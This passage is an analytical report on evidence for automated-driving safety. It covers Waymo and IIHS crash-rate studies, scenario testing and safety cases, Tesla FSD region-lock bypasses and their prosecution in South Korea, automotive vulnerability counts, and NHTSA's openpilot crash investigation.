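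There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that the zero-death calculation requires, but it does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes in the combined category, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to reach a statistical conclusion about deaths.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent analysis by IIHS, reached a similar result on injuries using a different method. It started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After excluding many duplicates and events such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, the researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered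 "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but the sample was very small.

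None of the crashes reported in the IIHS study involved a death. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, an average driver would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of deaths was therefore encouraging but proved very little about the risk of fatal crashes.

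The two studies find similar overall reductions in injury crashes, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's analysis concentrates on the busy districts where its cars drive and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, whereas IIHS used police reports from the whole urban area. IIHS also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes, because it left out those too minor for a police report. Waymo's analysis finds a 90% reduction in San Francisco, and the IIHS study finds about 76%. The estimated reduction in any one city depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and on which crashes are counted.

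Part of the difference in injuries arises because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from better driving.

Other critics object to comparing self-driving systems with average drivers, a group that includes drunk and distracted people. Streetsblog (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, considers that standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a system "safe". Waymo says a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but that nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

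The record also covers only certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's trouble with roadworks led to California's ban. Neither that trouble nor the illegal passing of school buses would have changed the crash figures much anyway, because the cars did not hit anything.

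Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It notes that researchers commonly do the same in studies of automatic emergency braking, and that dividing the data would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for judging the effect of the whole service, but it cannot show that next month's release is safe. To decide that, Waymo relies on internal tests and a safety case, and afterwards checks their conclusions against the crash record.

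### Choosing and weighting test scenarios

A scenario test can take place before a system carries anyone. The tester sets up a situation, such as a child stepping into the road, varies the distances and speeds, and observes whether the car crashes. The international standard ISO 34502 provides a framework for such tests. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short, such as when a camera works but the software mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost.

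Choosing the test cases is difficult. One source is past crashes. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver with their own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, crash records mostly contain human mistakes, so tests built only from them could miss errors that people rarely make, such as freezing halfway round a roundabout.

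Another method starts from ordinary traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose two tests that outsiders could run without knowing how a system works. The first resembles a driving exam and covers separate skills. For a car cutting in from the next lane, the researchers prepare it as follows:

1. They reduce the situation to two numbers, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, when the other car begins to move across.
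2. They work out which combinations are realistic from 11,701 cut-ins in recorded traffic.
3. For each combination, they calculate how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a crash, and compare this with how hard human drivers brake after real cut-ins. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1% of drivers brake that hard.
4. They discard cases that need almost no reaction and cases that nobody could survive without a collision.
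5. They choose test cases from the rest, placing them closer together where the risk is higher.

The spacing in the last step assumes that a car that passes one case can also pass similar ones, though the harder the case, the more similar the others must be. Once the cases cover the whole range, a system that passes them all receives a certificate of competence in that skill at a stated confidence level, such as 95%. But for the cut-in example, the researchers assumed that the chance of a hidden failure between a passed case and its neighbours was zero. The certificate's reliability depends on that assumption, which may not hold for a neural network.

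The second test looks for problems that nobody thought to write a case for. The system drives a whole route in simulated traffic, where the other drivers make human errors such as overlooking a car beside them. Serious errors are so rare that simulating them at their real frequency would take impractically long. The researchers therefore make dangerous behaviour more frequent and correct for this when they calculate the results, a technique called importance sampling.

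Suppose that in real traffic a driver runs a red light in front of the car once in 100,000 crossings, and the simulator makes this happen once in 10. The event is then 10,000 times too common, so a crash that follows from it counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. In general, if P(x) is the probability of a sequence of traffic events x in real life and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate over n runs is:

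crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x) ÷ q(x) over all runs that end in a crash

The weights remove the exaggeration without bias if the simulated people behave like real ones to begin with. In a check of this assumption against police data, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and real drivers in Michigan 3.00 times.

### What the tests found

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports the results. The main subject was Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system that researchers use widely. It was tested on 783 cases covering 14 skills in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town. Each case ran three times, because the same software can behave differently on different attempts, and one collision meant failure in that skill.

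Autoware passed on 6 of the 14 skills. It responded correctly to traffic lights, cars cutting in and pedestrians on marked crossings, often very cautiously. It collided in 79% of runs when a pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing, and in 71% when an oncoming car strayed into its lane. It also failed at unprotected left turns but collided in under 3% of those runs, a difference that a simple pass-or-fail result would hide.

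In the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The researchers skipped Autoware's perception software and gave the system the exact positions of everything around it, so the result reflects only its driving decisions. Errors in detecting other road users would probably add to the crashes.

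The laps also exposed specific faults. Autoware sometimes stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals. On roundabouts, it kept going when an aggressive driver pulled out in front of it, apparently because Autoware had priority. It also froze on a small roundabout, but only when another car entered at one particular position relative to it. The developers fixed this last fault after the researchers reported it.

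The first test could miss a fault like the one at the roundabout, which occurred in one arrangement of the cars but not in very similar ones. The test's cases are spaced out, so such an arrangement can fall between them. It therefore makes sense to run both tests.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on the real Mcity track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over. The only equipment they attached to the Tesla was a precise satellite positioning receiver, and they exchanged no data with its software. They first let the system set its own speed on the empty road, measured it at 20 miles per hour, and designed the test cases around that speed.

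The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample of such situations, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The test also provides little evidence about later versions of the software.

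### A safety case for one crossing

A safety case sets out why a collection of results should persuade anyone that a driving system is safe. Its basic parts are a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects them. A good case also includes rebuttals, which are reasons the claim might be false.

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle past one pedestrian crossing at 30 kilometres an hour. It claims that the shuttle will stop for anyone on the crossing. It divides this into two smaller claims, that the shuttle detects the person early enough and that it can then stop in the remaining distance.

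The company has recordings of 2,000 pedestrians, all of whom the software detected from at least 25 metres away. It also has track tests showing that the shuttle reacts within half a second and slows by 5 metres per second every second on a dry road. The shuttle travels about 4 metres before braking and 7 metres while braking, so it can stop in about 11 metres, which is less than the distance at which the software detected each recorded pedestrian.

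A reviewer then objects that the company made all its recordings around midday, and that a low sun might dazzle the camera. The company tests this and finds that the software sometimes detects people only 14 metres away. That is still enough on a dry road. But on a wet road the shuttle slows by only 3 metres per second every second and needs almost 16 metres to stop, so it could hit someone when the sun comes out after an evening shower. The company therefore limits the shuttle to 20 kilometres an hour on wet roads, which shortens the stopping distance to about 8 metres, and adds the limit to its claim.

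The reviewer could also object that there are too few recordings. By the rule used for miles, 2,000 detections without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about one in 670. The company might need many more recordings, or a second sensor that detects the people its camera misses. If it does neither, it should state the remaining risk in the case, so that whoever approves the shuttle can decide whether to accept it.

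Some of these claims can be checked after the shuttle enters service. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in a safety case still hold. At a crossing, the obvious indicator is the proportion of pedestrians the software misses. The shuttle cannot measure this directly because it has no record of people it did not detect. Engineers can monitor substitutes, such as the perception software's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day.

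The example is easy to divide because detecting and stopping are separate functions. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, the company may have no separate detection result to measure. It would then need to rely more on evidence of how the whole vehicle behaves.

### UL 4600, Assurance 2.0 and the risk of confirmation

UL 4600, a standard from the certification company UL, is a guide to assessing an automated vehicle's whole safety case. It covers more than ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, which deals with failures in electronic systems. A vehicle can meet ISO 26262 and still drive into someone if its software makes a bad decision without malfunctioning.

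The two standards may also encourage companies to develop their safety arguments at different times. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, cite earlier work that interprets ISO 26262 as allowing a company to assemble its safety argument just before launch, and UL 4600 as basing product development on the safety case. They add that ISO 26262 does allow companies to revise their work along the way, but that in their experience car companies often leave the argument until the end.

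A serious criticism of safety cases is that a company that gathers its evidence first tends to build an argument around whatever it already has. The shuttle company, for example, chose a claim that its midday recordings could support. Loba and colleagues write that this bias has led to severe incidents in other fields, including aviation. The people who write a safety case also usually want the product to go on sale, and may stop looking for problems once they have enough support for their conclusion.

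One response, which Loba and colleagues recommend, is to develop the safety argument together with the vehicle and to revise the argument for as long as the vehicle is in use. If the shuttle company had written down its claims before recording anything, somebody might have noticed that it would need recordings made at sunset.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses the bias more directly. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), it makes rebuttals, called defeaters, a formal part of the case. Developers must search for reasons why the system might be unsafe, then answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is a judgement that no credible new information would overturn.

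The method also restricts how an argument may move from one claim to the next. It allows five kinds of step, which the shuttle example can illustrate:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, as when "safe at the crossing" becomes "stops for anyone on the crossing".
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as replacing "stops in time" with "needs less distance than it has".
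- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, in this case detecting the person and stopping.
- Calculation supports a claim with numbers, such as the stopping distance.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to test results, such as the recordings.

A step in the argument may also need a side claim to justify it. The recordings support the claim about the shuttle only if the 2,000 pedestrians resemble the people who will use the crossing. When the company writes that down as a separate claim, it is easier to notice that sunset recordings are missing.

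This reply to the criticism is sensible but partial. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, list confirmation bias and the difficulty of handling defeaters in practice among the method's remaining problems. They also say that it offers no standard way to check that a case covers every relevant danger. Their remedy is a template with questions for developers at each stage of a product's life, on matters such as people, machines, methods and the environment. Such a template cannot make a team search hard for a result that would delay the launch, even if it reminds them to consider sunset.

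Loba and colleagues argue that managers need a convincing safety argument to protect themselves and their companies after an accident. A company that expects a court to read its safety case has a good reason to be thorough, but it may also hesitate to record unresolved doubts. Any method that relies on developers to challenge their own work therefore benefits from outside reviewers who have access to the raw results and no stake in the launch date.

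### When the developer is unknown or will not help

These kinds of evidence are much less useful when nobody will answer questions about the software. A mileage record needs counts of crashes and miles, and some knowledge of which software version was driving. Even established robotaxi companies withhold their driverless mileage. A modified copy of openpilot that a few hundred people have installed may have no complete record of crashes, miles or versions.

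Crash reports can still be of some use without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among automated vehicles with the mix among human drivers. This can show where a system is relatively weak, but not whether it is safe overall. In Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of injury crashes in the human benchmark and nearly half of Waymo's own, although Waymo has about half as many of them per mile. Their share is higher because Waymo's rates of other injury crashes are even further below the benchmark. An investigator who saw only the mix for an unknown system could not tell whether rear-end crashes had become more common or other crashes had become rarer.

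Scenario tests are the best option because they need only the vehicle. An authority that seized or borrowed a car with unknown software could take it to a track, as the Michigan researchers did with the Tesla, and observe how it reacted to a dummy child. The testers would have to guess its operating domain, probably from the roads where people had been using it. They would also have to record exactly which software was installed, since the owner could replace it within hours of the test.

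The more thorough test on simulated roads is harder to run on a closed system. To use it with Autoware, the researchers had to send the positions of virtual cars into the software. If a system does not accept such input, testers would have to feed artificial images to its cameras and other sensors, which may be difficult without the developer's help. A short series of track tests is more practical and can quickly reveal a dangerous system, since even one low-speed collision with a dummy is a good reason to keep a car off the road. Passing these tests is weaker evidence of safety, because ten successful stops leave most of the car's driving untested.

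A full safety case depends on the developer. Outsiders can read open-source code and test particular claims, such as whether openpilot's separate controller limits steering, but they cannot reconstruct how an unknown developer chose the training data, which faults appeared during development or who will respond to new ones. If the developer is anonymous, nobody is responsible for keeping the safety case valid after the next update. An authority can therefore find grounds to refuse an unknown system by testing it in a car on a track, but it would struggle to find enough evidence to approve one.

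## Whether access controls hold in practice

An authority that finds an unknown driving system dangerous still has to keep people from using it, and it relies heavily on access controls in the vehicle to do so. The best-documented recent failure of such a control involved car owners rather than remote hackers, and owners have the keys, a private place to work and plenty of time.

The public evidence is skewed because access controls that hold go unreported, and when one fails without obvious signs, only the manufacturer may be able to tell. The known cases are therefore much better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail.

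### Tesla's region lock

By early 2026, owners in Europe and Asia were buying add-on devices, for about €500 each, that bypassed the region lock on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. According to Electrek, the devices connect to the car's internal network, so a user needs physical access to the car but no help from Tesla. The car then runs Tesla's own driving software on roads where that software is not authorised.

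Many of these owners had a grievance because Tesla had sold them a function they could not yet use, and the Dutch approval that European owners were waiting for had been delayed several times.

Tesla first warned Korean owners, by email and in its app, that it knew of various ways round the lock and would end service for anyone it caught using them, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on 5 April. Tesla also identified cars from their logs and removed the function remotely, which returned the cars to basic Autopilot. The car news site Carscoops quotes the on-screen notice to owners: "Your vehicle has detected an unauthorized third-party device." Teslarati (2026) listed Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the places affected.

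The company also emailed owners that they were "100% liable for any accident that occurs" while they used a device. A carmaker cannot decide who is liable, although the person supervising a Level 2 system is the driver in any case. Tesla's other warning, that the devices threaten cybersecurity, is more convincing, because the buyer is connecting hardware from an unknown seller to the network that carries steering and braking requests.

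Removing the function did not end the practice. In June, a little over two months after the bans, Kocpc described social media posts offering unlocked Teslas for rent in China. The posts do not show how many such cars there were. Renting adds a further risk because the driver may never have supervised the system before, and if Tesla then disables the car, it punishes the owner rather than the driver.

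Some of the bans may not have been permanent either. Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), an article on a car accessory seller's blog, reported in August that Tesla was restoring the function to some owners. It relies on a single post on X, so it is weak evidence.

It is also unclear how many cars had the devices. Reports of the crackdown often give a figure of 100,000, but they use it for different things. Gear Crushers' *Tesla Disables Hacked FSD as Over 100,000 Cars Use Illegal Mods* uses it for cars with illegal modifications. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, a summary of an article on the car site Autoevolution, uses it for cars in which Tesla disabled FSD worldwide. The figure appears to have started as a claim about installations in China alone and to have taken on other meanings as websites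 rewrote the story. The accounts by Electrek and Carscoops give no total. Tesla presumably knows how many cars it acted against, but it cannot count devices it failed to detect.

### The Korean prosecutions

South Korea treated the bypass as a crime. Only Teslas built in the United States may use Full Self-Driving in South Korea, and in April those were the Model S, Model X and Cybertruck. Most Korean owners have a Model 3 or Model Y built in Shanghai. Under the Automobile Management Act, anyone who makes unauthorised changes to software that could affect safe driving risks up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $13,200 in April).

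By May the South Korean authorities knew of 85 cases of illegal activation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, mostly in Chinese-built cars. *Illegal Activation of Tesla FSD AI System in South Korea*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, notes that officials had referred cases to the police but that privacy rules hampered enforcement. One difficulty is probably that the best evidence of an unlocked system is in Tesla's logs, which also record where and when a customer drives.

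The transport ministry asked the police to investigate, and on 27 October the Seoul police announced that they had referred 80 owners to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of Korean news agency reports, adds that some owners bought devices from Europe or China and others built their own. The 80 suspects were counted separately from the 85 earlier cases, but the two groups may overlap heavily.

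News outlets disagree about whether the 80 Tesla owners accused of unlocking Full Self-Driving in South Korea were arrested. *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* (Kenney, 2026) reported arrests, while *Schwarzfahrer: Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* (Schock, 2026) reported that the police referred the owners without arresting them. Schock is probably right, since IT之家's account of the announcement also mentions a referral and no arrests. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving* likewise says the authorities "identified" the drivers. All 80 remain suspects, and the prison terms and fines in the headlines are maximum penalties that no court has imposed.

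The police said they acted because the unlocked function might misjudge road conditions or do something the driver did not intend. But the alleged offence concerns permission, so prosecutors do not have to prove that any of the cars drove badly. According to Schock, the police knew of no crashes that resulted from the bypass. With so few cars, though, a system considerably worse than a careful driver could easily have gone a few months without a crash.

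### Lawful use without a Korean test

Less than three weeks before the police announcement, members of South Korea's parliament asked Tesla about owners using the function lawfully. *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 45,000 US-built Teslas with Full Self-Driving were on Korean roads, although no Korean authority had evaluated the system's safety. Tesla's country manager, Seo Young-deuk, told the hearing on 8 October, "We have not requested any tests from the authorities." Seo said Tesla would take part if the government set up a procedure.

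The 45,000 may be a count of eligible cars, not of people who use Full Self-Driving. *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that about 20% of the Teslas registered in South Korea qualify because they come from the United States, and that the rest come from China. Tesla has sold more than 170,000 Shanghai-built cars in South Korea since 2023. If those are roughly the other 80%, about 43,000 cars are eligible, close to the reported figure. Some of their owners have probably never paid for Full Self-Driving.

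These cars may use Full Self-Driving in South Korea because of a trade agreement under which the country accepts US safety standards for cars built in the United States, without requiring Korean safety certification. The agreement does not cover cars built in China, even if an American company makes them. The US standards do not cover how well software drives, so the American certificate that South Korea accepts provides no evidence of Full Self-Driving's competence.

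EconoTimes' *South Korean Group Seeks Order to Halt Tesla FSD Marketing* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that South Korea's transport ministry told a lawmaker that Tesla's FSD broke several Korean rules, including one that requires drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. But the ministry also said that it could not block FSD on US-built cars because there was no international standard. There is a UN regulation on driver assistance, but the United States does not belong to the agreement behind it, so the ministry may have meant that no standard binds both countries.

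In South Korea, the owner of a Tesla Model X from California can legally use Full Self-Driving, while the owner of a Model Y from Shanghai who has fitted a device to enable it could go to prison. Korean examiners have not tested the software in either car.

The distinction has some basis. Tesla chose to release the function for the Model X in South Korea and can support it there with updates. The Model Y has an extra piece of hardware that nobody has checked, and Tesla may disable its driver assistance at any time. These are fair reasons to worry more about the Model Y, but they come from Tesla's decisions and the car's origin. South Korea has no test results of its own showing whether the Model X drives safely in Korean traffic.

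Tesla applied for certification about two weeks after the hearing. Certifying the Chinese-built cars would remove the main reason for the region lock in South Korea. If they failed, the ministry would be in an awkward position, because it would have evidence against software that it says it cannot block on the US-built cars.

Tesla's marketing may have increased demand for the devices. The company's figures show that 99% of the new cars it sold in South Korea in 2025 could not legally use Full Self-Driving. A consumer group alleges that Tesla nevertheless advertised the function as "coming soon" and posted a demonstration filmed in the country without clearly explaining which cars qualified. Full Self-Driving once cost 9.04 million won there, more than ten times the price of a device. In November the group was preparing to ask the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which was already investigating,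 to stop the advertising. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

### Devices that silence driver monitoring

Tesla's cars prompt drivers to show that they are paying attention, and some owners have bought devices that suppress the prompts. Like the region-lock devices, these require physical access to the car. They do not change the driving software, but they let a driver ignore the road for much longer than Tesla intended.

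In a prominent example described by Electrek, Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that promotes Full Self-Driving, published many videos of journeys in which the driver never touched the wheel and the usual prompts did not appear. Electrek concluded that the account's owner was evidently using such a device, and reported that he dodged questions about it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, regularly shared the videos. The August report that Tesla was lifting bans came from a post by the same account.

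Electrek calls defeating driver monitoring "arguably a more dangerous modification" than opening a region lock. This seems right, because a driver who unlocks Full Self-Driving in Seoul may still watch the road and correct its mistakes, while one who silences the prompts in an approved country has a better-tested system but may not be watching when it fails. The two kinds of device can also be used together, so one car could have both problems.

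The US regulator NHTSA shut down some earlier products that defeated Autopilot's monitoring. It later wrote to Tesla about "Elon Mode", a hidden setting in the company's own software that reduces or removes the prompts to drivers. The agency was concerned that the setting could lead to "greater driver inattention". Such a setting requires no add-on device, and a check that relies on the maker's keys gives no protection against it because the maker has approved it.

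NHTSA has less power over owners than over sellers. It can treat a company that sells a device as an equipment manufacturer, as it did with comma.ai, but it has no similar authority over a person who builds one at home. The American rule against disabling safety equipment does not apply to private owners, and it probably does not cover Tesla's prompts.

Tricking the driver monitoring system is also harder to detect than bypassing a region lock. Use of Full Self-Driving in a country where it is not approved stands out in the maker's logs, but a record of constant attention may come from a driver who was attentive.

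### What 413 reported flaws can show

Unlike an owner, an intruder has to find a way into the car. In October 2026, the University of Gothenburg announced a study in *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* suggesting that the known weak points are moving from the vehicle to the services connected to it.

Srijita Basu and four colleagues at Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology did not attack any cars. They collected 413 reports of flaws in automotive software, dated January 2022 to September 2024, from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws, and checked them against other sources. They then sorted the flaws by the software affected, by severity and by the stage of development at which each one arose. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, gives the main results:

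| Where the flaw was | Share of the 413 |
|---|---|
| External applications, such as phone apps, websites and cloud services | 36.2% |
| Chip systems and embedded software | 23.5% |
| Telematics, which record and send data about the car | 14.8% |
| Everything else | 25.5% |

*Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since an earlier study covering 2010 to 2019. Differences in how the two studies classified flaws could have produced this increase, so Basu's team also applied the earlier study's method to the newer records and found that the share of flaws in external software still rose.

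*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45% of the 413 flaws had a high severity rating. The largest group arose during coding and the next largest during design. Basu was surprised by how basic some of the flaws were, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

The count does not measure how many cars an intruder could take over. A flaw in a phone app may expose a customer's address without giving access to the brakes, and Basu stresses that the findings do not mean every reported flaw is remotely exploitable. Only 17 car-related flaws from the study period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but the gap between 17 and 413 is a good reason not to treat the 413 as break-ins. Boháč, in *Hackeři mohou převzít kontrolu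 nad autem, aniž by se ho dotkli*, went even further than that and described the study as an experiment in which hackers took control of steering and braking.

Totals also depend heavily on what researchers include. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, by Basu and Staron, counts 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024, or about 20 a month. The newer study has about 13 a month for a period entirely within the older one. *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company PCA Cyber Security found 345 in the second quarter of 2026, or 115 a month. The company classed 161 of them as high severity, up from 75 in the previous quarter. That rise is more informative than any comparison with the Swedish totals, because one company produced both figures. But its definition of high severity covers both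 control of major vehicle functions and access to personal data, so the increase could be mostly in threats to privacy.

The researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects connected with automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries (a library is ready-made code that programmers reuse). This shows how one flaw could reach several makers' products, but it does not prove that any car on the road contains an exploitable version of these libraries.

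Some access control flaws let an attacker interfere with driving, while others only expose data. In 2015 researchers gained remote access to a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and interfered with driving functions. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install corrected software. In December 2024 it emerged that a cloud service had left data on around 800,000 electric cars from Volkswagen and its sister brands open on the internet for months, including precise locations and owners' contact details. This was a serious failure of access control, but the data could not be used to steer a car.

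Basu recommends strictly separating the systems that drive a car from those that connect it to the outside world. This separation might have stopped the Jeep attack at the entertainment system, but it would not have helped the Volkswagen owners. Nordqvist points out more generally that a secure login cannot replace controls inside the vehicle, and that those controls cannot protect data held elsewhere.

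Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that an attacker would usually have to defeat several layers of security to reach the steering, and would then struggle to drive the car as a person would. It considers data theft and fleet-wide shutdowns more realistic threats. A remote shutdown needs no driving skill and can affect many vehicles at once. Norwegian investigators, for example, found that the manufacturer of some Chinese-built electric buses had kept remote access to certain systems, and the authorities worried that someone could use it to stop the buses.

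### Prevention and detection

The cases differ in the access they took and in how the failures came to light.

| Control | Access that defeated it | How it came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's region lock | Physical access to the car | Tesla's vehicle logs; later, a police investigation | Remote removal of the function; prosecution |
| Tesla's driver monitoring | Physical access, or a hidden setting in Tesla's software | In one case, videos without the usual prompts | Regulatory action against devices; a letter to Tesla |
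| Separation of systems in the Jeep | A remote connection | A demonstration by researchers | A recall to update the software |
| Protection of Volkswagen's cloud data | An internet connection | A whistleblower and ethical hackers | The leak was closed |

All four controls failed to prevent the misuse or intrusion in question, and the region lock is the only one whose maker is known to have found the failure through its own monitoring. The lock still probably kept the function off in most ineligible cars in South Korea, with help from the price of the bypass devices and the threat of prison. Tesla has sold more than 170,000 of these cars there since 2023, and the authorities had heard of 85 bypasses by May, or about one for every 2,000 cars, though the true number is certainly higher.

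Tesla used its logs and remote removal to act quickly against the unlocked cars it detected. The devices had begun to spread widely in March, according to a post that Teslarati reproduced, and the company was already disabling cars by early April. The Korean police referred their suspects to prosecutors more than six months later. In both cases, people had already driven on public roads with the function unlocked. The police also found owners exchanging advice on how to hide what they had done, so those Tesla caught may have been the less careful ones.

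Stronger access controls might have prevented more of this misuse. The devices worked through the internal network, which suggests that the cars accepted messages there without checking them well enough. Tesla could sign a permission for each car and have the driving computer verify it before switching the function on. UN Regulation No. 155 does not require makers to authenticate every internal message, so this protection is largely up to them. The protection would still have to withstand an owner with unlimited time and physical access to the computer.

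Driver monitoring is harder to secure than digital signature checks, because a computer can verify a signature with near certainty but can only estimate whether a person is paying attention. Devices that imitate an attentive driver exploit that uncertainty. Regulators may have more success acting against the sellers of these devices, who have to be easy for customers to find and so are easy for regulators to find.

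## Whether unapproved driving systems crash more than approved ones

People who bypass an access control, or whose car never had an effective one, can drive on public roads with software that no authority has examined. Finding out whether they crash more often than other drivers requires counting both their crashes and the miles they drive. The most useful official count so far covers openpilot.

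NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26007, on 21 September 2026. It covers openpilot and comma.ai's three latest models, the comma three, comma 3X and comma four, about 30,000 devices in all. The agency listed five crashes in which a car with one of these devices hit a slow or stopped vehicle in its own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and as many as 11 people were injured, some seriously.

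### What NHTSA has confirmed

NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", according to Lambert, who quotes the agency's opening document. The agency did not say how many. The difference between "on" and "engaged" matters because, as 汽车商业评论 points out, a device can be powered on while the person does all the driving.

Even if openpilot was engaged, it may not have been responsible for braking, because on some models it only steers. In *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, Castillo (2026) recalls early reports from owners of Rivian electric cars that openpilot relied on Rivian's own radar to keep its distance. Castillo had not checked whether it still does. Investigators therefore have to establish which system controlled the speed in each crash. For now, NHTSA says only that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded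 to the in-lane vehicles".

The agency learned of the crashes from companies' crash reports, a consumer complaint and its own enquiries to police. Lambert found four of the five reports in NHTSA's public data. Only one of those four describes a fatal crash, so the missing report probably describes the second.

汽车商业评论 describes two apparently non-fatal crashes. In September 2025 a 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead of it on a Missouri highway at about 82 miles per hour, causing serious injuries. Honda reported, based on a police report and a lawsuit, that the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep. In July 2026 a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 miles per hour.

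If the Missouri driver was asleep, the device's camera should have detected it. Investigators need to know whether driver monitoring was working, what warnings it gave and what the car did when the driver did not respond. Without assistance, a sleeping driver would probably have drifted out of the lane within seconds. Lane centring can prevent that, but it can also keep the car at full speed until it reaches a stopped vehicle. Driver assistance may therefore change the kinds of crashes people have as well as the number.

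### The Louisiana crash and the question of forks

The fatal crash in the public data happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, where a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle. State police, as reported by IT之家, described what appears to be the same crash. They said the RAV4 struck an empty, marked police car from the town of Gonzales, which was standing in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.

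Comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software instead of the company's own version of openpilot. IT之家 identifies the software as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. NHTSA thinks some of the other crashes may also have involved forks, but it has not said which.

The driver's condition may also have contributed. In August, police arrested a Washington man they accuse of driving into a Gonzales police car in February while high on MDMA, killing two people (WBRZ, *Washington man accused of driving high on MDMA during fatal Ascension Parish*, 2026). This is almost certainly the same crash, because the place, month, police car and number of deaths all match. The accusation remains unproven.

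This crash therefore has at least three possible causes: an impaired driver, a modified program, and a weakness that the fork inherited from openpilot. If FrogPilot's developers had changed the part that failed, the crash would be weak evidence about comma.ai's own release. If they had kept comma.ai's driving model and it failed to detect the police car, the official version might have done the same. To distinguish between these causes, NHTSA would need to know exactly which version was installed and what commands it sent to the car.

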